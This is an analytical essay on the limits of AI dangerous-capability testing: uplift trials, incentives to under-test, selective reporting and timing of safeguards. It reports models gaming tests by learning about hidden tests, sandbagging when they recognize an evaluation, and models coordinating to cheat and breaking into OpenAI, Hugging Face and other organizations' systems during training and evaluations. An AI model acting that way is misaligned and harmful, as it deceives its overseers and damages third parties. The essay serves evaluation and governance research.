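Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the trial that CSIS mentioned, which tested whether the advantage persists in laboratory work. They recruited 153 participants around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

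For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease.

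Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which would raise a rate of 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial gave no evidence that the models increased completion, but it couldn't rule out a large increase.

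The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to succeed. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

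Partial progress suggests that the models helped a little. Participants with models had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, which put the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one but refers to a different quantity.) Hong and colleagues interpret the results as a modest benefit and warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

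An inconclusive trial can still inform people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results beforehand. The median predictions were that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would succeed. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the outcome, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent succeeded with models and 5 percent without, they put the risk at 0.7 percent. The respondents had stated how different results would change their view of the risk, which counts against the charge that the trial was theater.

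### Why the novices failed

The trial's models were old by the time the results came out in February 2026. One of the trial's organizers wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models launched while it was running. Whether newer models would do better depends on what held the novices back.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and struggle to get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a model with better biology knowledge might not help much.

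The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. To check, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They focused on one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the handwork look like the obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces. By their last attempt, 27 were using a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded. The 12 successes are 41 percent of that group, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

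Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely, though the 41 percent figure may overstate the other participants' chances, since people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the lab. The analysis also didn't test novices with a 2026 model. But it does undermine any use of the 2025 result to reassure people about current models. A company that cited the trial as proof that its newest model can't help novices would come close to theater, because the trial can't inform a decision about a model that no participant used.

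### Better studies, and what to do before they finish

The organizer writing for METR wants large trials about twice a year and quick benchmarks on each new model in between, with the trials used to check what the benchmark results mean. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, while its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of building a leading biology benchmark. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are there.

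The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial turns out badly. This is reasonable for a closed model, but it fails for an open-weight model or if the harm during the months between trials would be intolerable.

Trials with novices also leave out other people who might do harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points to AI agents that can run some biological design software by themselves and let experts test many more designs. Studying that threat would require skilled participants and tasks that have no established protocol. The METR post acknowledges that such studies will be substantially harder, starting with recruiting the experts.

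In the meantime, a company can treat ambiguous test results as a reason for safeguards, as several did in 2025, including Anthropic, which activated its stronger protections that May. The METR post similarly recommends that companies build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because good filters take months to develop. A company that explains its decision this way can't fairly be accused of theater, because it is telling people that the tests didn't settle the matter.

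But the approach works less well for measures that a company can't take alone. Anthropic found that it could add filters for biological weapons at reasonable cost, but that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

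## How rules tied to test results distort the tests

A company that has to interpret an ambiguous result also bears much of the loss if it decides that its model is too dangerous, because it may have to delay a product or stop work. Critics infer that attaching consequences to a test can make it less reliable, even if it is well designed.

Two well-known laws describe the effect. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Most people now quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics, that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is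 meant to measure.

Neal (2013), in *Information Economics and Education Policy*, distinguishes statistics that inform the public, such as birth and death records, from those that governments use to hold agencies accountable, such as the share of reported crimes that police solve. The people a statistic describes have little reason to change it when it only informs the public. They have a strong reason once it determines their funding or reputation, and they often keep the underlying records. ASCD, an association for educators, notes that large gains on American states' high-stakes school tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests. If pupils had learned more, scores on both kinds of test should have risen.

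An AI developer has a reason to test weakly for dangerous capabilities, because a high score may oblige it to add safeguards or hold back the model. This reverses the usual pressure on a test, as in schools, which gain from high scores and so may drill pupils on the questions. Campbell's closest precedent comes from policing. The reference entry *Campbell's Law* recounts that police forces judged on the share of crimes they solved left some complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the crime.

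Developers' incentive to score low on these tests has limits, because they also advertise high scores. A company that promotes its model as an expert programmer can't easily claim that the model is bad at hacking. It can more easily understate skills that few customers pay for, such as troubleshooting work with viruses.

Pressure for a low score can affect how hard evaluators try, which results the developer reports, how it trains the model and how it interprets unclear results. A model that recognizes a test can also distort the result, even if the developer does nothing to cause this.

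### Weak elicitation

Honest evaluators can still test weakly. They could always try another prompt or tool, so they stop when time or money runs out. A team also has more reason to look for mistakes in its setup after an alarming score than after a reassuring one. It will therefore tend to correct mistakes that raised the score and miss those that lowered it, even if both kinds are equally common.

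Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of underestimating their models by doing too little to elicit their capabilities, and of publishing too little for outsiders to tell how serious the problem was. This doesn't prove that incentives caused the underestimates, since Meta's hacking test also greatly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, a competitor's model, when Meta had no release decision that depended on the result. But a company whose release does depend on the result has a reason not to look for a better test setup.

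OpenAI's audit of an ordinary coding benchmark shows how closely a developer will examine a test when it wants a high score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects, with hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the benchmark were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix, and others checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84 percent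 on the full benchmark.

This finding also applies to danger tests, where the consequences are worse. A task that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable. That hurts the developer on a coding benchmark, so the developer will eventually investigate, but it helps the developer on a danger test, where the fault can be left alone. Such faults are also hard to find, even for people who look for them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated in an audit that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken as well. The company warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, and it uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

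The first audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Contamination matters less for danger tests because it raises scores, so it would cause a false alarm rather than false reassurance. Developers have no reason to contaminate these tests, though they might be too quick to blame contamination for a high score that reflects real skill.

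### Choosing which results to report

A developer can also run several honest tests and publish only the most favorable result. The clearest case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons and found that the organizers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

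Choosing the best of many scores biases the result upward, even when every score is genuine. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations of that error above the true value. Meta's versions presumably did differ in quality, so some of its advantage may have been real. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

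The same selection could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model would score above a threshold in 70 percent of reasonable test setups. A developer that tried five independent setups would have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one score below the threshold. Developers usually run their own danger tests, so they could do this without a leaderboard operator's cooperation.

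Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Preparing a model for a test in this way raises its score, so it does not help a developer that wants a low one.

None of this shows that a developer has hidden an alarming result, but readers often can't rule it out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and called for more transparency where reporting remains limited. Singh and colleagues propose that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. For danger tests, the equivalent would be for a developer to name its tests and setups in advance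 and report all the results, including those from setups it later rejected.

### Lowering the score but not the ability

A developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities without removing the capabilities themselves, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers might do this if they had an incentive to make their models appear less capable, but does not claim that any developer has done so.

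Companies often lower a model's score without intending to distort the test, because training the model to refuse dangerous requests reduces its score without removing the knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards. A company that published only the later result could make a capable model appear to lack dangerous knowledge without saying anything false.

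Pressure for a low score can also have a good effect. A developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data so that the model knows less. Regulators would want to encourage this, so a falling score isn't suspicious in itself. Evaluators have to find out whether the model has lost the skill or only stopped showing it. Comparing scores can help, as it did with the school tests. If a model improves at every ordinary biology task but suddenly gets worse on a known test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators should investigate.

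### Reading an unclear result as a safe one

Holden Karnofsky has given the most direct testimony about pressure on risk assessments. He worked with METR on the original idea of if-then policies and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time implied that once a model crossed the next thresholds, for weapons and for automating AI research, the company would have to protect it against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

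Declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have done Anthropic great damage and, in Karnofsky's view, brought the public little benefit. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities in question and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the same problem as a perverse incentive that could give people a misleading picture of the risk.

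Karnofsky led the revision that dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, and this account is part of his case for the revision, so he isn't a neutral witness. But he took part in the process, and few insiders have publicly described this kind of pressure on their own company's assessments. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, but it can't establish whether the pressure changed a decision, because someone under pressure may not notice its effect.

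Companies don't always read unclear test results in their own favor. In 2025, several responded to such results by adding safeguards against biological misuse. Companies may be more willing to do this when the response costs them less. Suppose a pause would cost a company 1 unit, the harm it might prevent would cost society 20, and the company would bear a tenth of that harm. The pause is worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of harm is above 5 percent, but for the company only if it is above 50 percent. Between those figures, the company benefits from judging that its model is below the threshold for a pause. If the response is instead a filter that costs 0.05 units and prevents the same harm, the figures fall to 0.25 and 2.5 percent, so the company gains from reading the results in its own favor in far fewer cases.

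A test can leave a lot of room for such readings. METR (2026) estimated a "50 percent time horizon" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long it can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by finding out about hidden tests instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts.

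| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a rule had required action at 50 hours, whether it applied would have depended on the scoring method. METR had a standard method before it tested the model, so it had less room to pick a convenient one. But that method counts cheating as failure and produces the lowest of the three figures, even though a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. A model that cheats more may therefore look safer on a danger test scored this way.

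METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable at software and research tasks than the best existing models. It therefore judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but METR could no longer decide the matter from the test built to measure the ability.

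### Models that recognize the test

Evaluators now also have to consider whether a model is behaving differently because it recognizes the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that growing evaluation awareness could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. A model that recognizes a test might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that the aim of sandbagging is often to avoid further oversight.

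Researchers have shown that models can underperform strategically. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach language to apes, points out that in prominent experiments the researchers had told the model to underperform or given it a reason to. Those experiments therefore don't show that models underperform unprompted in real safety tests. Still, a rule that ties release to test results may give a model such a reason, if it knows about the rule and prefers one outcome to another.

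Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, thinks existing tests of models' ability to act covertly are weak, because the models probably recognize the tests, may not have been pushed to show their full capabilities, and could plausibly sandbag. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests that a developer could answer such doubts by arguing that the model is incapable of sandbagging, that monitoring would reveal it, or that the developer has taken steps that prevent it. The first argument relies on another capability test, which the model could also sandbag.

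Goodhart's law also makes reassuring behavior harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly open about its misbehavior and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehave much less, they may be safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out.

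### Secret tests and outside testers

Keeping a test secret works best against cramming. After its audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks, although they cost more to produce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI developers compete partly on benchmark scores. Making the benchmarks private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation covers only developers who want high scores, and the researchers present it as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction.

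Keeping danger tests secret would make it harder to train a model to fail particular questions, and new questions might be harder for a model to recognize. But secrecy doesn't address weak elicitation or a convenient reading of the result, and it prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. If the tests keep changing, evaluators also can't easily compare a new model with an old one. In cybersecurity, secret tests can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

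Outside testers address more of the problem, because they don't lose money if a model scores high. Campbell also favored them, citing a school experiment in Texarkana where an outside evaluator uncovered the corruption of the tests. But AI testers depend on the companies for access. Axios reports that researchers have little time and often share a connection that limits how much testing they can do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may also face a conflict of interest if the developer pays them. An evaluators' forum has proposed minimum conditions covering access, payment and recusal.

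METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how outside testers can gain access by giving up some independence. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual protections and let it read the raw chain of thought, so METR could test much more thoroughly than the public could. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns people not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could make outside testers more independent by guaranteeing them access and the right to publish.

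### Softer consequences

If burdensome responses cause the distortion, a company could require less burdensome ones. Anthropic did so in 2026, when it replaced its implied commitment to pause with regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. Karnofsky argues that staff can assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't automatically force the company to stop. He also thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says the old policy led Anthropic to build strong defenses against people trying to extract weapons advice because staff could see how to reach that goal, while the more distant security goals mostly created pressure.

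This remedy may improve elicitation and lead to more honest readings of the results, but it weakens the response premise, the assumption that someone acts on what the test finds. Nobody has measured how often companies acknowledge dangerous cases or act on them, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that under a strict rule a company acknowledges half of the dangerous cases and acts on 90 percent of those, or 45 percent of the total. Under a softer rule it might acknowledge 80 percent but act on only 40 percent of those, or 32 percent of the total. The public would hear about more dangers even though the company acted on fewer. The softer rule would match the strict one only if someone acted on about 56 percent of the cases the company acknowledged.

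The case for softer consequences therefore depends on whether governments, customers or other companies respond to more candid reports. Williams and Freund doubt that they would respond as strongly to a report as to a pause. A company that stopped work would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, but they expect a weaker reaction to a report that called the risk unacceptable and still justified release. Anthropic also still writes most of the assessment itself. Even so, Williams and Freund prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They worry more about companies that copy the weaker commitments without adopting the reports, since those companies would drop the promised response without providing better information.

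## Whether a test would give warning in time

Even a company that reads its test results honestly needs them early enough to act. Evaluation-based governance therefore relies on a safety buffer between the capability level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous. Because the buffer is an amount of capability, the time it gives a developer depends on how fast models improve.

### The timing condition

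Suppose a capability passes the trigger the day after a test. Nobody will know until the next test. The developer then has to run that test and put safeguards in place. The trigger works only if the capability takes longer than all of this to cross the buffer:

time to cross the buffer > gap between tests + time to test + time to put safeguards in place

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the time to cross the buffer is the number of doublings in it times the doubling time. With a buffer of two doublings, the trigger is set at a quarter of the dangerous level. Suppose the developer tests every three months, takes a month to test and needs six months to put safeguards in place, for a total delay of ten months. If capability doubles every seven months, the buffer gives 14 months of warning, and the safeguards are ready four months early. If it doubles every four months, the buffer gives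 eight months of warning, and the safeguards are ready two months late. The trigger leaves no margin once the doubling time falls to five months.

Weak elicitation shortens the warning. If evaluators bring out only half of what a model can do, they will detect the trigger one doubling late. At the four-month pace, this takes away another four months, which leaves four months of warning against ten months of delay. At the slower pace, the same mistake would cut the warning from 14 months to seven, which is also shorter than the delay.

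The ten-month delay is hypothetical, and real delays vary widely by safeguard. A company might need only weeks to extend a filter it already runs, but years to build the defenses against state-backed hackers that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not finish in time. The doubling times are less speculative because several organizations have measured them.

### How fast models are improving

Most estimates use the 50 percent time horizon that METR also calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with more tasks and found much faster growth in recent years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, but that figure appears to rest on METR's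 measurements, so it is not independent confirmation. AISI separately measures the time horizon for hacking tasks, using an 80 percent success rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Warning from a two-doubling buffer |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| METR, software tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 12.9 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
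| METR, software tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| METR, software tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months |

Only the two slowest estimates give more than ten months of warning, and newer data have superseded both. But the margins are thin. METR's confidence interval for the period since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so two doublings could take from 7 to 10.6 months. A regulator relying on that estimate couldn't tell whether the trigger in the example would work.

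A developer also has to know how far a model is from the trigger now, and that distance is less certain than the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or more than half the buffer in the example.

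Task length is also only an indirect measure of danger. METR explains on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can score. The human times are for someone new to the project, who would be slower than the person who normally does the work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. These figures don't measure how quickly models are getting better at helping a novice produce a virus.

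Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend greatly overstates what models can do in real work. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he says that the length of real tasks models complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's own update that November also found that models were weaker outside tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

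If causing serious harm takes the kind of judgment that models still lack, developers have more time than the table suggests. A long weapons program more plausibly requires that judgment than hacking does. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, and CSIS notes that AI development favors skills that are easy to check. For cyberattacks, the benchmark trend is therefore probably a better guide to how much time developers have than models' record on office work.

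### What shortens the warning

The timing condition assumes smooth progress, but models arrive one at a time. If a new model is two doublings ahead of the last one, the old model can be below the trigger while the new one is already at the dangerous level. The buffer therefore has to be wider than the largest jump from one tested model to the next. AISI could not tell whether the jump it saw with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also warned that jumps don't require a new release, because a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved further on in training) did noticeably better than the first.

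A steady gain in skill can also produce a sudden increase in danger. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, halving the failure rate at each step from 10 to 5 percent raised completion from about 3 to 19 percent. Halving it again would raise completion to 44 percent. Evaluators who track only completed attacks would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise. Counting the steps completed, as AISI does, gives earlier warning.

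Models can also improve after the test, as people build better tools around a released model and give it more computing power. In AISI's simulated attacks, performance looked likely to keep rising beyond the limit of 100 million tokens, and recent models gained the most from extra tokens. As with poor elicitation, the test then understates what the model can do, and the gap grows after the evaluators have finished. Testing again helps only if the developer can still restrict the model, which it can't do once the weights are public.

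Tests also run out of hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

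Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 40-hour tasks and the trigger is set at 10-hour tasks. A test suite with a 16-hour ceiling can show that a model has passed the trigger, but it may not distinguish a model at 17 hours from one at 35. The developer would then know that the buffer between the trigger and the danger point has started to shrink, but not how much is left. If the trigger is above the ceiling, the suite can't detect when a model passes it.

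Evaluators can write harder tests, but these may not stay hard for long. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites LAB-Bench, a biology test published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 percent scored by experts with internet access. In November 2026, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its own suite. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

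### Models at work before release

A test timed to a public release misses whatever a model does inside the company beforehand. Developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining this practice at Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. It found that staff were using unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Employees with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though the estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate such gains.

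Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Such acceleration could shorten the doubling time while a capability is crossing the buffer. If the first doubling takes four months and the second takes three, a two-doubling buffer gives seven months of warning instead of eight. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that how fast progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks increase.

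The same investigation produced a real case of a late warning. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying, less tentatively, that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

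METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the date in question. At a pace of one doubling every four months, nearly a full doubling would occur in the time it took to establish whether a threshold had been reached, before anyone built a safeguard in response. The delay did no evident harm, since METR agreed that the risk was low, but outsiders can't easily check that judgment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

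### Harm during testing

The timing condition also assumes that the test itself is harmless, but during OpenAI's hacking evaluation in July 2026, the models being tested broke into Hugging Face.

The cause went back several weeks. Drawing on a later timeline of the incident, CSIS describes how models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating, although nobody had asked them to hack anything. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used while breaking into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

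At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Misconfigured test environments caused the breaches, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies later paused some of their work. The damage in these cases was far less severe than the mass casualties that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, but it occurred before the evaluators had a result to act on.

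To test whether a model can break into computers, evaluators have to let it try, often without the refusals that would restrain it in public use. They therefore have to contain the model before the test begins, against a capability that nobody has yet measured. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already do harm in training or internal tests. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar argument in *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*. It wants a global halt before dangerous capabilities mature, and would use evaluations to decide when it should begin.

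The Hugging Face case is better evidence against OpenAI's response than against early warning. OpenAI had a warning weeks in advance but treated it as a set of software faults to repair. However, the warning came from an outage during training, not from a capability test, so a company that looked for danger only in scheduled evaluations could have missed it.

### Karnofsky's argument against a single line

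METR's 2023 template let a developer with dangerous rivals keep scaling if it admitted the danger and pressed governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks this exception rested on a mistake. He no longer expects a company to cross any single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

The timing condition shows why the two requirements conflict. With a four-month doubling time and a ten-month delay, the line must be at least 2.5 doublings below the dangerous level, or less than a fifth of that level. If governments needed two years to agree on a response and carry it out, the line would have to be six doublings below, at under 2 percent of the dangerous level. An official asked to halt a major industry because of such a result would reasonably want more evidence, and by the time it existed, it could be too late to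 prevent the harm.

Karnofsky gives the example of biology, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated stronger protections in May 2025. He expects companies to face this kind of ambiguity for a long time, and thinks that one company slowing down alone during that period would look like it was raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out that a pause meant to raise the alarm could someday be the best option, but he objects to promising one in advance.

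Political events in 2026 mostly fit this account. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Real break-ins and an appeal from the head of a leading developer did not persuade Trump. This evidence covers one government over a few months, and a worse incident might have changed the response.

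The argument is strongest against a single threshold that must trigger both a company's own safeguards and a call for collective action. It is weaker against a policy with several thresholds, where an early one requires filters and better security and a later one requires the company to ask for collective action. A company can act on the early threshold without persuading anyone else. But the later one may still be reached too late for governments to prevent the harm.

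### Wider buffers and earlier tests

Defenders can accept that today's arrangements are too slow and still think they can be fixed. Possible fixes include widening the buffer, testing more often and starting work on safeguards before a test shows they are needed. The table shows the effect of each change on the original example, with capability doubling every four months. It assumes that monthly testing cuts the gap between tests from three months to one, and that advance preparation cuts the time to put safeguards in place from six months to two.

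| Arrangement | Total delay | Warning | Warning if elicitation falls one doubling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Monthly tests | 8 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Safeguards prepared in advance | 6 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Buffer of three doublings | 10 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| All three changes | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |

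With monthly testing alone, the warning time only equals the delay. Preparing safeguards in advance or widening the buffer is enough on its own if elicitation is good, but not if elicitation falls short by one doubling. Combining all three measures leaves a margin of four months even with that shortfall.

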